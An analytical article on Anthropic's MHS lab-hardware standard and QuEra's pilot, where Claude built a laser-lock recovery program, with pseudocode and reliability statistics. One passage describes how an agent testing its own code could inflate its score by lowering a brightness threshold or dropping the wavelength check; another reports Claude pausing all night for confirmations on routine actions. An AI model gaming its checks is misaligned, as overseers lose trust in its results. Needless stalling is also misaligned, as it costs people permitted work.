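According to noze's review of the pilots, Carnegie Mellon University ran the only published test of whether an MHS system blocks unsafe actions. Its researchers connected a liquid handler, which dispenses measured volumes, to an optical plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras. Three computers with incompatible interfaces controlled the equipment. The arm was run by a scheduler that monitored a folder for job files, and the liquid handler could be controlled only through a Windows scripting interface.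 The plate reader had no programming interface, so the driver had to operate its on-screen controls.

Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor-built system. Anthropic says MHS cuts integration to "hours or minutes". Carnegie Mellon's experience supports the claim of hours, but minutes seems realistic mainly for adding a device to a system that already works, as with the camera at Janelia. At the University of Washington, a doctoral student took just under a week to write drivers for six instruments and connect them.

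The Carnegie Mellon team then created six faults on purpose:

- a missing plate
- a plate turned the wrong way
- a reader that was already busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that the system could not reach
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. This is encouraging, but a system that caught only 61% of faults would still catch six in a row about one time in twenty. The team also chose the faults itself, and all of them were detectable before anything moved, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a plate slipped while the arm was carrying it.

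The faults were at least realistic. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company that is also trying out MHS, traces about 80% of its robot-arm errors to misplaced labware. In its demonstration, an arm could not find a rack of tubes. Claude used cameras to work out what had happened, and Automata's platform assessed Claude's proposed fix before carrying it out. A laser can hop to another mode at any moment, including halfway through a movement, so a check before the start covers less of the risk than it does for a robot arm.

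Carnegie Mellon also had the agent run a real experiment, which measured how a response changes as a substance becomes more dilute. A coloured dye stood in for a drug. The first run started at 200 micrograms per millilitre, which was so concentrated that the signal saturated and the data fitted the expected curve poorly. Without human input, the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. The second curve fitted well.

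The team had designed the agent to make such decisions. But elmerdata.ai points out that the published account doesn't explain how the team decided what the agent could change or use up. Every device stayed within its limits while the agent altered the experiment. An agent at the University of Washington had less freedom. It watched a reaction that copies DNA and asked the researcher whether to stop the reaction. MHS permits either arrangement, so each laboratory has to choose how much freedom to give its agent.

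Limits of this kind mainly protect equipment, but they can sometimes protect an experiment too. At Janelia, for example, a cap on laser power keeps an agent from bleaching the sample. Such limits would not catch QuEra's laser locking to the wrong mode, because every voltage would be within range and nothing would overheat. The laser would be useless for work with the atoms, so the recovery program itself had to check for a wrong-mode lock.

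A "read" command isn't always harmless, either. elmerdata.ai notes that some measurements use up material or expose a specimen. Reading a laser's wavelength changes nothing, but sweeping the piezo to find the cavity's resonance breaks the lock.

### How MHS compares with older standards

Much of what an MHS driver does is not new, because laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments. SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory equipment, dates from 2018. Each instrument provides a machine-readable description of its commands and readings, and software can find it on the network without manual set-up. OPC UA, which comes from industrial automation, gained a laboratory extension called LADS in January 2024. LADS covers details such as whether a device is calibrated.

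Zhu and colleagues argue that these standards suit programs whose commands are set in advance, whereas an agent chooses its commands as it runs. In SiLA 2, an instrument's developers write a fixed description of it, which allows no negotiation while the instrument is running and gives no hazard rating for each command. LADS relies on templates and cannot assemble a new procedure during a run. The electronic instruments on a laser table often use an older standard called SCPI, a common set of text commands for equipment such as oscilloscopes and signal generators. SCPI standardises how commands are written but gives software no structured way to find out what an instrument can do.

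Zhu and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because they are proposing a rival to MHS called the Lab Agent Protocol, which so far exists only as a design. Under the protocol, an operator's approval of a hazardous action would be valid only for that task with those exact settings, so an agent could not obtain approval for a small movement and then use it for a large one.

According to noze, MHS adds a device description meant for a model to read, including the physical constraints and safety limits. For QuEra's laser, this puts an expert's warnings in the same place as the commands. This is useful but fairly modest, since an engineer could also give an agent a SiLA 2 interface and a well-written manual. elmerdata.ai found no evidence in the published sources that MHS works better than the older standards.

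### What MHS can't provide

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) compares MHS with earlier software interfaces rather than with a general-purpose robot brain. MHS carries commands and measurements but doesn't give a model an understanding of the physical world. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude, which learns about that world through text and images, still needs expert oversight there.

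Genentech, a biotechnology company, ran into this problem. Its researchers used MHS to automate a standard test of how much protein a sample contains, and asked Claude to find the best pipetting speeds. Claude settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

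Bubbles were harder to handle. They form easily in thick solutions and distort both the volume the pipette draws up and the final optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude treated it as a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles. The researchers explained the cause and told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, which it did for the rest of the run. They then saved the lesson for later use.

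A tag in the driver could have warned Claude about bubbles, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Lasers pose the same problem. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose faults in QuEra's hardware either. A low cavity signal could come from a blocked beam, a dirty mirror or a failing detector. The agent gets the same low reading in each case, but an expert can find the cause by inspecting the hardware.

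Some recoveries also need a person to do physical work. Tetsuwan Scientific, another company in the preview, used MHS in a test for pollution in a Californian creek, and a camera detected bubbles in one of the reagents. According to Anthropic, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. elmerdata.ai notes that, according to Tetsuwan's own report, the agent also messaged an operator, who carried the sample to the centrifuge and back.

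MHS also requires a programming interface, which some equipment lacks. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add interfaces to existing products and to build new ones with MHS already installed. A driver can sometimes use on-screen controls instead, as with Carnegie Mellon's plate reader. But an agent can't adjust a mirror mount that has only a hand-turned screw until someone fits a motor.

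### Whether the specification is public

Anthropic does not appear to have published the specification by early December 2026. In August it said it would do more work on safety evaluations, then release MHS as open source along with what it had learned from the preview. On 29 August, noze found no official repository, only projects by outsiders, including one whose developers said they were waiting for the real specification. In October, *Physical AI* still described MHS as a research preview.

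Outsiders therefore can't yet examine how the driver enforces its limits or what happens if it fails. No public tests exist for checking whether a device complies with the standard. Anthropic and its partners supplied all the reported demonstrations. Anthropic says that MHS works with any company's models, and Jonah Cool, who leads its science partnerships, told Forlini that the company wants to spare scientists "vendor lock-in". For now, laboratories must apply to Anthropic for access to try the standard with another model or repeat QuEra's experiment.

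## How Claude wrote the recovery program

Four QuEra specialists had already written a recovery script by hand. A laser-systems engineer knew how and why the lock fails, a software engineer handled the commands to the instruments, an algorithms designer worked out the recovery logic, and a tester looked for faults that would make it fail. Their script followed the same steps an expert takes at the bench. According to noze, an attempt took about 150 seconds and succeeded 58% of the time.

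At that rate, 42 of every 100 lost locks still needed a person. The script ran the same fixed sequence each time, so if it failed to fix a fault once, it was likely to fail again. The chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was therefore probably lower than the 93% (1 − 0.42³) expected if the attempts were independent. QuEra says the script could handle only the failures that the people who wrote it had thought to list.

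Accounts differ on how long the script took to write. QuEra's press release and longer article both give two to three weeks, and Gonzales repeats that figure. noze, summarising QuEra's case study on Anthropic's site, gives several months, and elmerdata.ai traces the longer figure to Anthropic's announcement. The shorter figure may be calendar time and the longer one total labour, since four people working full time for two to three weeks put in eight to twelve person-weeks, or roughly two to three months, but this is a guess.

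The difference matters because Claude's program also took weeks. That saves a lot of time compared with several months, but little or none compared with two to three weeks, in which case the benefit is how much better the new program works.

### A loop with four roles

noze reports that the new program came out of a loop with four roles. A fresh instance of Claude, meaning a new run of the model with no memory of earlier ones, filled each role:

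1. One instance proposed a way to make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Another wrote the change into the script.
3. A third ran the script on the live laser and logged every step.
4. A fourth read the log and decided what to change.

In an invented example of one pass, the first instance proposes not moving the birefringent filter after the beam is blocked, and the second adds that rule to the script. The third closes and opens a shutter twenty times, and the laser recovers nineteen times. The fourth finds in the log that the wavelength had shifted by 0.003 nm before the one failure, which is the distance to the next resonance in a 10-centimetre reference cavity. The fourth instance therefore suggests checking the wavelength before moving anything, and the next pass starts with that suggestion.

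noze doesn't explain why each role had a fresh instance, but there are two likely reasons. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the logs of hundreds of passes would soon exceed it. An instance that didn't propose a change may also judge the result more critically. The drawback is that a fresh instance knows only what someone, or some file, passes on to it.

Anthropic's *long running Claude*, a guide to leaving Claude at work on a computing cluster, deals with the same problem. It recommends a progress file, clear rules and a *test oracle*, a dependable way to tell whether a result is right. The rules go into a file that Claude keeps in view and can edit as it works. In software, the oracle might be an older program whose answers are known to be correct. On QuEra's testbed, the cavity signal and the wavelength reading could serve as the oracle.

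Logging every step makes such a loop much more efficient than counting successes. Suppose one version of a script works 90% of the time and another 96%. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors), an experimenter needs about

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² = 4 × (0.090 + 0.038) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 140

trials of each, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If a trial takes 20 seconds, including the time to create the fault, 140 trials take about 47 minutes. A twelve-hour night has room for about 15 such tests. Hundreds of passes in a night would leave only a few minutes for each, so most of them must have relied on a handful of trials. That is too few to measure a percentage, but even one logged failure can show which step went wrong and what the instruments read at the time.

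The loop ran unattended overnight for hundreds of passes. By morning, noze reports, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time on the development run. That is 25 times faster than the hand-written script, and the failure rate fell from 42% to 4%.

The 96% may overstate the program's reliability, because Claude had been revising the program to fix faults in that same run. The later trials are better evidence. In those, the finished program recovered the laser 695 times out of 700 with no agent involved. The whole job took more than one night, because the overnight loop could start only once Claude could operate the laser safely and test its own attempts.

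Other researchers have divided experimental work between agents. *QuOptLab* (2026) describes a "scientist" agent that analyses measurements and proposes the next experiment, and an "experiment" agent that moves the instruments and reports back. They work in a simulated optics laboratory, which checks for collisions and confirms that a gripper has reached its target. If an operation fails a check, the simulation rejects it and returns the reason to the agent.

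A simulation is cheaper and safer than a real laser, but it contains only the faults someone has programmed into it. A real laser also warms up, ages and reacts to people walking past. QuEra calls its live testbed the "single biggest enabler" of the pilot, which seems plausible because the hand-written script had failed on exactly the cases its programmers had not foreseen.

### From a fixed sequence to a decision tree

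noze attributes the improvement to a change in the program's structure. The old script was a linear sequence that went through the expert's whole procedure whatever the fault. After a briefly blocked beam, most of those steps are a waste of time. Some could even do harm, because moving the birefringent filter while the laser is in the right mode may push it out of that mode.

Claude turned the sequence into a *decision tree*, a program that chooses each step based on instrument readings. If the frequency has barely moved, adjusting most of the laser's controls would achieve nothing, so the program adjusts only one or two.

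The program starts with no information about what went wrong. QuEra's list of possible causes includes a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise that upsets the laser's tuning, and small and large frequency hops. The program reads the instruments, classifies the disturbance and runs the matching recovery. It doesn't always need to identify the cause. A knocked table and a blocked beam can both leave the cavity dark and the wavelength unchanged, and the same small adjustment may fix either.

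Branching programs of this kind existed long before the pilot. Besides its routine for mode hops, the strontium clock in *A low maintenance Sr optical lattice clock* has a routine for two lasers that copy the frequency of a master laser. Each laser can do this only within a certain range of electric current. When one stops copying, the software moves that laser's current up or down by half the range and checks a wavemeter. If neither setting works, the software tries again with a larger estimate of the range.

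QuEra says that Claude did nothing a person fundamentally could not do. Its advantage was the number of cases it could work through, including every neighbouring mode, every outdated calibration and every way of locking to the wrong frequency. A person could write the decision tree, but it would be unreasonable to check hundreds of its paths by hand on a real laser. QuEra didn't report a comparison with its four specialists using an automated test loop, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from Claude's ideas and how much from running hundreds of tests.

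The following program is invented to show the structure. Its thresholds suit an 800 nm laser and a 10-centimetre reference cavity, and the real program has to distinguish more kinds of fault.

```
ILLUSTRATIVE RECOVERY PROGRAM

target = 800.0000 nm
offset = difference between the wavemeter reading and the target,
         ignoring its sign

start when cavity_signal stays below 0.8 for 50 ms
        or offset is more than 0.001 nm

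repeat up to 5 times:

    switch feedback off and clear its integral term
    read offset

    if offset is more than 0.2 nm:          (large mode hop)
        turn birefringent_filter towards the target,
            past the point where the laser leaves the wrong mode
        ease it back quickly
        read offset again

    if offset is more than 0.001 nm:        (small hop, or what remains
        step etalon until it is less         of a large one)

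    sweep piezo slowly, and stop if cavity_signal rises above 0.8
    switch feedback on and wait 0.5 s
    read cavity_signal and offset again

    if cavity_signal is above 0.8 and offset is less than 0.001 nm:
        report success and stop

report failure and call an engineer
```

The 50-millisecond delay at the start prevents false alarms. *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* describes a simpler program that monitors only the light passing through the cavity. Vibrations occasionally make that light jump, which triggers an unnecessary recovery.

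Suppose someone reaches across the table and blocks the light to the cavity for a second. The cavity goes dark, and after 50 milliseconds the program switches off the feedback, before windup can push the piezo far. The wavemeter, which gets its light from upstream of the person's hand, reads 800.0002 nm. The offset is below both thresholds, so the program skips the filter and the etalon and goes straight to the piezo.

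If the hand is still blocking the beam, the sweep finds no light and the program tries again. Once the beam is clear, the sweep finds the resonance, the feedback takes hold and both readings are correct. The filter and the etalon have not moved. If the hand stayed in the beam for all five attempts, the program would report a failure even though nothing was wrong with the laser. Trials on the hardware are a good way to decide how long to wait and how often to try.

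A hard knock causes a large mode hop, sending the laser to 800.4800 nm. That is 0.48 nm from its target, or about one 225 GHz filter jump. The program turns the filter until the laser leaves the wrong mode, then eases it back. The wavemeter now reads 800.0300 nm, much closer but still outside the second threshold, so the program steps the etalon until the reading is 800.0009 nm.

The piezo sweep happens to go the wrong way and reaches the next cavity resonance, at 800.0032 nm. The cavity lights up and the feedback holds the laser steady, but the laser is 1.5 GHz from its target. A script that stopped at the first bright signal would report success here. This program compares the wavelength with the target, finds an offset of 0.0032 nm and starts a second attempt, in which only the etalon and the piezo have to move because the filter is already in the right place.

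The second fault takes more steps to fix, and those steps are slower. In QuEra's final trials, recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the fault left the wavelength unchanged, and about 10 to 14 seconds after the largest hops.

### Two conditions for success

QuEra's program needs two confirmations before it reports success: a cavity signal that shows a lock, and a wavemeter reading that agrees with the target. Each of the four possible combinations points to a different state of the laser:

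| Cavity signal | Wavelength | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Right | Locked at the target frequency |
| Bright | Wrong | Wrong-mode lock |
| Dark | Right | In the right mode but off the resonance, or something is blocking the light |
| Dark | Wrong | Mode hop |

A program that checks only the cavity can't distinguish the first two rows, and one that checks only the wavelength can't distinguish the first from the third because a wavemeter is too coarse to confirm a lock. *A self-injection locked DBR laser for laser cooling of beryllium ions* (2018) describes holding a laser on frequency with a wavemeter alone. The method is simple and good enough for some jobs, but the reading is precise to a megahertz at best, a thousand times coarser than QuEra's illustrative limit of one kilohertz.

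The wavemeter can also be wrong. *Automation in quantum logic experiments with cold molecular ions* (2025) notes that changes in temperature and humidity affect a wavemeter's accuracy, and that the laboratory it describes regularly calibrates its wavemeters against a laser locked to a very stable cavity.

In the invented program, the tolerance of 0.001 nm corresponds to about 0.47 GHz, so a wavemeter that is off by more than that would make the program reject correct locks. The resonances are 1.5 GHz apart, so the program would accept the neighbouring one by mistake only if the error exceeded about 1.03 GHz, which is the spacing minus the tolerance. A slowly drifting wavemeter would therefore cause a run of failure reports well before it caused a false success. This order is safer because a failure report brings an engineer, while a false success lets the computer run with its laser at the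 wrong frequency.

The molecular-ion laboratory's software also checks the lock by slightly varying the voltage that controls a laser and analysing how the frequency responds. If the reading becomes unstable, the software starts an automatic relock. Unlike reading a wavemeter, this test disturbs the laser a little, but it gives evidence about the lock that doesn't depend only on the wavemeter's absolute accuracy.

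### Why the program stays outside the fast feedback

The finished program is a Python script, according to elmerdata.ai. Python on an ordinary computer is far faster than a language model, but it is too slow and irregular for the inner feedback loop, which has to react within microseconds. An ordinary operating system can interrupt a program for much longer than that.

Claude's program therefore supervises the existing feedback loop. It monitors the lock and, after a fault, moves the coarse elements to bring the laser back to where the fast loop can hold it. This doesn't require microsecond timing. Recovery takes several seconds, and checking the laser a hundred times a second is enough to detect a fault within 10 milliseconds.

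The separation also limits the damage a programming mistake can do. A crash in the fast feedback loop would break the lock immediately, but if a supervising script crashes while the laser is locked, the loop can keep running and hold the laser on frequency until the next large disturbance.

### What the engineers did

The engineers set the scope, reviewed each step and decided what counted as proof. QuEra says this role became more important once Claude was running the experiments.

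The definition of proof mattered because Claude was both writing the program and testing it. A program's score can rise without the program recovering the laser more often. For example, lowering the brightness threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 would count more attempts as locks, and dropping the wavelength check would count every wrong-mode lock as a success. An agent might make either change in good faith because the threshold seemed too strict or the check seemed slow. If people set the conditions for success and Claude can't change them, the score can rise only if the program gets better at recovering the laser.

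Evgeny Ostroumov, who led the laser side of the work, provided what QuEra calls the "physical reality check". More than once, Ostroumov stopped Claude before it put effort into things that "looked right and were not". QuEra gives no examples, but one might be a setting that works all night because the room is cool and then fails in the afternoon. The logs from that night would show it working, but someone who has worked with the laser for years would be suspicious.

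QuEra had described this danger in July, in its rules for AI agents that work on its control code. An agent can confidently rewrite a calibration routine without knowing how fragile the routine is. The change looks reasonable, but nobody has checked it against the real machine, and QuEra calls such "plausible-but-unverified" work the dangerous category. The rules require an agent that submits a change to state which commands it ran, what passed, what failed and what it left unchecked. A person then reviews the change.

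The loop ran overnight without the engineers, so they probably could not review every step. They presumably read the logs and the changed code the next day, before the work continued. If so, the device limits were the main protection overnight, and the engineers' review protected the quality of the program. A bad idea could still waste several hours before anyone saw it.

### Where Claude fell short

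Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. According to noze, this was because it understood the equipment through its programming interface, not as a physical object. Genentech's agent had a similar limitation and mistook a bubble for a software fault.

This is a particular problem for a loop that improves a program by reading logs of its failures. Suppose dust on a mirror lowers the cavity signal from 0.95 to 0.75. If the threshold is 0.8, every recovery now fails. An engineer would check the optics first, but the instance that reads the log sees a program that has stopped working and may suggest longer sweeps or a different order of steps. These changes can't help, and some may make the program work less well once the mirror is clean.

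The finished program has the same limitation. It can recover the laser from a disturbance, but it can't clean a mirror or replace a detector. In those cases, it can at best avoid reporting success, so that someone knows to inspect the hardware.

Claude also lost time by often stopping to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky. Some experiments stayed paused all night because nobody was there to answer. If Claude asks a question at 10 p.m. and an engineer replies at 8 a.m., the laser is idle for ten hours, long enough for 300 two-minute passes.

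QuEra accepts these pauses. Its team wrote that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". noze agrees that this is a trade-off rather than a defect to fix quickly. The limits in the drivers already blocked commands that the engineers had identified as dangerous, so some of the pauses were probably unnecessary. But no list of limits is complete, and an action can set the work back without damaging anything. For instance, if a permitted movement spoils a careful alignment, an expert may need hours to restore it.

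elmerdata.ai also supports a strict approval requirement but warns against applying it to every routine step, because people who receive too many requests may start approving them without thinking. It suggests that a laboratory approve a defined procedure and a budget of resources in advance, and that the agent ask only about significant departures from them. At QuEra, that could mean approving any sweep of the piezo within its limits for the whole night, while a change to the pump laser's power would still wait for a person.

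Such an arrangement would save many of the lost hours, but the engineers have to decide in the evening which actions are routine. This is difficult in some of the same ways as writing the script by hand, which required foreseeing every fault. An oversight matters less here, though, because Claude stops and waits if it encounters a situation that nobody has approved in advance, and the laboratory loses only a night's work.

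## Testing the recovery program

QuEra tested the finished program on faults that the team caused on purpose. The test covered seven kinds of disturbance, with 100 timed trials of each. The program received no information about which fault had occurred. No agent took part, so Claude couldn't revise the code between failures, as it had during development.

QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* names disturbances ranging from a blocked beam to a large frequency hop, and engineers can produce all of them on a test bench. A motorised shutter can block the beam for a set time, and a small weight dropped on the table gives a repeatable knock. A voltage added to the piezo's supply imitates electrical noise. An engineer can force a mode hop by stepping the etalon or turning the birefringent filter away from its setting.

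Such disturbances also happen by accident in laboratories. The *Tutorial on laser locking techniques and the manufacturing of vapor cells* (2024) describes a laser system in which the main threats to long-term stability are pressure changes from moving doors and loud noise that shakes the cavities. A program can often restore that system's lock by returning the controls to their last recorded settings. The same method might work after a brief knock to QuEra's laser, but not after a mode hop, so the seven kinds of disturbance differed greatly in how hard they were to recover from.

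According to noze, the team used the same randomised set of disturbances as in the development run. Randomising helps because conditions in a laboratory change during the day. If all the large hops had come at night, when the room was quiet and its temperature steady, the program might have seemed better at handling them than it really was. But because Claude had developed the program on these kinds of fault, the test measured how reliably the program handled familiar problems and gave little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

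### The results

The program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds when the disturbance left the wavelength unchanged, and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults. The program never reported success when it had failed.

All five misses had the same cause, which QuEra describes as a condition of the rig, not a software fault. In each case, the program correctly did not report a lock. elmerdata.ai considers this the most important part of the result, because a wrong lock reported as a correct one is "the failure mode that matters".

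The program's success rate rose from 96% in an overnight run during development to 99.3% in the final test, although programs usually do worse in a final test. It missed five times in 700 trials. At a 96% success rate, the team would have expected about 28 misses, and the chance of five or fewer is about one in ten million. Either the program or the testbed must therefore have improved after the overnight run. Further work on the program seems the likelier explanation, since the whole job took weeks.

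### How certain the success rate is

Another 700 trials would probably not produce exactly five misses again. Wilson's formula, which works well when failures are rare, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed success rate of 695/700, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 98.3% to 99.7%, so the program might fail as often as once in 60 recoveries or as rarely as once in 330.

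This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful because the five misses shared a cause. If a loose connector caused all five within one hour, for example, the test recorded only one episode, which is very little evidence of how often such episodes happen. At the same 95% level, one episode is consistent with an average of 0.025 to 5.6 episodes per 700 trials. If each episode causes five misses, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 4%, a much wider range than Wilson's formula gives.

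If the engineers found and permanently removed the cause shared by the five affected trials, those trials are a poor guide to future performance, and the failure rate can be estimated from the other 695, all of which succeeded. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the true failure rate. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 695 trials without a failure would put the failure rate below roughly 0.43% with 95% confidence.

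The correct calculation depends on whether the condition can return and whether a commercial machine could develop a similar one. QuEra counted the five trials as misses, which is the right choice for an operator because a computer with no working laser is out of service whether the fault is in the software or in a connector.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of false reports of success. There were none in 700 trials, so the true rate is probably below 3/700, or about one in 230 recoveries (0.4%). The bound is looser for hops, which matter most because they are much more likely than a briefly blocked beam to leave the laser in the wrong mode. If small and large hops were two of the seven kinds of fault, they account for only 200 trials, and the upper bound for them is 1.5%.

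The accuracy of the false-report count depends on how the team checked each recovery. If the team used the same wavemeter that the program reads, they would have missed any false report caused by an error in that instrument. Checking with a second wavemeter would remove most of this doubt. Testing the light on the atoms would be even better, since they respond only to light at the right frequency.

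### The 43 spontaneous mode hops

The laser also hopped to another mode by itself 43 times during the pilot, and it recovered automatically every time. The testbed was in a working lab where people walked past, so these faults came from both the surroundings and the laser itself. They are valuable evidence because they occur under more varied conditions than the hops engineers force, which are all produced in much the same way. For example, a spontaneous hop can follow an hour of slow warming that has also shifted the etalon and the piezo.

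With no failures in 43 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/43, or about one hop in 14 (7%). QuEra would need about 420 recoveries in a row to show with spontaneous hops alone that the failure rate is no higher than the 0.7% in the main test. The 43 hops also may not have been independent. If most of them happened on a few afternoons, they tested the program under fewer conditions than 43 independent hops would have.

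It is also unclear how many of these recoveries the finished program made. In its press release, QuEra credits "the AI agent" with recovering every time, while The Quantum Insider credits the controller. The program changed throughout the pilot, so earlier versions may have handled some of the hops, possibly with Claude still involved. The 700 trials are better evidence about the finished program, even though they used artificial faults.

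### How much faster the program is

Dividing an expert's 300 to 600 seconds, and the hand-written script's 150, by the times of Claude's program gives the following speed-ups:

| Compared with | Wavelength unchanged (0.9 to 5.4 s) | Hardest faults (10 to 14 s) |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 56 to 670 times faster | 21 to 60 times faster |
| The hand-written script | 28 to 170 times faster | 11 to 15 times faster |

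The program's speed-up over an expert ranges from 21 to 670 times, so a writer could defend almost any number in between. The hardest faults give the fairest comparison because those faults still needed an expert. The figure of 670 compares the program's quickest recovery from an easy fault with an expert's slowest recovery, probably from a much harder one.

Gonzales avoided the problem by giving the actual times. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA used a single figure in its headline, *ШІ налаштовує лазери квантового комп’ютера в десятки разів швидше за людину* (2026), or "AI tunes a quantum computer's lasers tens of times faster than a person." "Tens of times" is about right for the hardest recoveries. But the article compares seconds with minutes for restoring the lock, which is a different job from tuning.

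Ratios also exaggerate differences that hardly matter in practice. A 0.9-second recovery is more than 15 times faster than a 14-second one, yet both save nearly all of the expert's five minutes (299 and 286 seconds, respectively).

For easy faults, the program's speed is fairly ordinary. The laser in *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* recovers in about a second with a conventional program. The older laser in *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* took a median of 16.6 seconds, longer than QuEra's program takes for its hardest faults. But neither of these programs has to recover a Ti:sapphire laser from a mode hop. QuEra's program does this in 14 seconds without an expert, which is the more impressive part of its result.

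When recoveries are this short, it matters when timing starts. The field-deployable laser waits about half a second before it treats a drop in light as a lost lock. That delay is more than half of QuEra's fastest time but only about 4% of a 12-second recovery. An expert's 5 to 10 minutes cover only the work at the bench and leave out a much longer delay, while someone notices the fault, calls the expert and waits.

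### Counting the failures as well

A comparison of successful recoveries also ignores what happens after a failed one, when an expert still has to do the job. The average time until the laser works again is roughly

T = t + (1 − s) × E,

where t is the time the program takes, s is its success rate and E is the time until an expert has fixed the laser. The calculations below use 7.5 minutes (450 seconds) for the expert's work and 6 seconds as a typical time for Claude's program. The night-time figures assume that the expert needs an hour to reach the lab.

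| Method | Expert already in the lab | Expert an hour away |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 450 s | 4,050 s |
| Hand-written script, then expert | 339 s | 1,851 s |
| Claude's program, then expert | 9 s | 35 s |

Although the old script took only 150 seconds, during the day it saved just a quarter of the expert's time on average, because it succeeded only 58% of the time and the expert had to handle the remaining cases. Claude's program is about 50 times faster than an expert who is already in the lab and about 116 times faster than one who has to drive there. The program does the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes from the expert's travel time.

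At night, the rare failures cause most of the remaining delay. Waiting for an expert after a failure accounts for 29 of the average 35 seconds, and the program's own work takes the other 6. Halving the failure rate would therefore save more than 14 seconds on average, compared with 3 seconds from halving the program's recovery time. For a machine far from any expert, the uncertainty about the five misses matters much more than whether a recovery takes 5 seconds or 14.

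### What a buyer would still want to see

A buyer would first want the success rate for each kind of fault. If the five misses were spread evenly, the program is about equally reliable on every kind. If all five came from large hops, it recovered from 95 out of 100 of those, a success rate with a 95% interval of about 89% to 98%. Even 100 successes in 100 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

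The success rate for each kind of fault matters because a laser in service won't experience all seven kinds equally often. Anthropic writes that the controller recovers the lock "99.3% of the time without human intervention", but this figure applies to a test with equal numbers of each fault. Suppose the program always recovers from six kinds and succeeds 95% of the time on the seventh. If the seventh kind makes up 60% of the faults on a particular machine, the success rate there falls to 97%. With the separate rates, a buyer could calculate the success rate for the mix of faults on their own machine.

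The full spread of recovery times would be useful too, because a range such as 10 to 14 seconds doesn't show whether most recoveries were near the bottom or the top. The builders of both ultra-stable lasers published histograms. The one for the older laser shows that 86% of 157 recoveries took less than 20 seconds.

Those builders also checked the older laser's quality after recovery by relocking it 100 times and measuring its spectrum ten times after each relock. Measuring the spectrum would be a sensible addition to QuEra's test, because the program's two checks could pass even if the laser were noisier than before the fault.

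Faults outside the seven kinds are harder to test because someone has to think of them first. A second knock could arrive while the program is still recovering from the first. A wavemeter could freeze and keep sending its last good reading. If the laser then hopped and locked in the wrong mode, the cavity would appear bright and the wavelength correct, so the program could report a false success. elmerdata.ai recommends testing laboratory agents on such out-of-date readings and reporting the results separately from the ordinary success rate. The same test would suit a fixed program. The program should respond to a frozen wavemeter by reporting a failure and calling an engineer, but a test that counts only recoveries would score that response as a miss.

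More trials of the existing kinds would take little time. At 20 seconds each, including the time to create the fault, all 700 would take less than four hours. In a week of continuous running, the testbed could complete about 30,000. If none of them produced a false success, the upper bound would fall from 0.4% to 0.01%. However, these trials would still cover only the faults the engineers had chosen, on one laser, in one week's weather.

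Testing how the program handles an ageing laser would take months of operation. Over that time the pump laser's alignment can drift, dust can settle on the mirrors, and the positions at which the filter and the etalon change mode can move. A useful record would list every lost lock, what the program did and whether anyone had to step in. elmerdata.ai asks for a similar record, including any trials the testers excluded and how much human help each kind of failure required. The 19-hour unattended run after the tuning was too short to provide such a record.

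The program would also need testing on other lasers of the same model. Two units can have slightly different crystals, coatings and alignment, so a sweep that is just long enough to free one laser from the wrong mode may be too short for another. The simplest test would be to run the unchanged program on a second unit, then recalibrate its thresholds and run it again. If the first attempt worked, QuEra could copy the program from machine to machine. If only the second worked, each new laser would need its own calibration, and the effort required would depend on whether Claude or an engineer had to do it. QuEra says only that any lab can build a controller "the same way", not that the same controller will work on every laser.

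## Tuning the lock and moving to a second wavelength

A laser that recovers its lock in seconds can still lose it often. With the feedback settings QuEra had been using, the testbed's laser lost its lock about 1.6 times an hour. Once the recovery program worked, the team asked Claude to improve the lock itself. Claude still takes part in this tuning.

### How to describe a laser's noise

The University of Colorado Boulder compares frequency noise to the static on a radio signal. A *noise spectrum* shows how much the laser's frequency fluctuates at each speed. Slow fluctuations, such as those from a warming room, appear at one end, and fast ones, such as those from a feedback loop that overcorrects, appear at the other. "Noise at 220 kHz" means that the laser's frequency swings up and down 220,000 times a second, regardless of the colour of its light.

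If S(f) is the strength of the frequency noise at speed f, the typical size of the laser's frequency error is

σ = √(∫ S(f) df).

The *linewidth* is the width of the peak in the laser's spectrum. For noise that is equally strong at every speed, with S(f) = S₀, the linewidth is πS₀. A laser with S₀ = 1,000 Hz²/Hz has a linewidth of about 3 kHz. Adding up the same noise to 1 MHz gives a typical error σ of about 32 kHz, about ten times the linewidth. The two figures differ because a fast frequency wobble reverses before it has shifted the light's phase very far. It adds weak sidebands on either side of the peak but hardly widens the peak.

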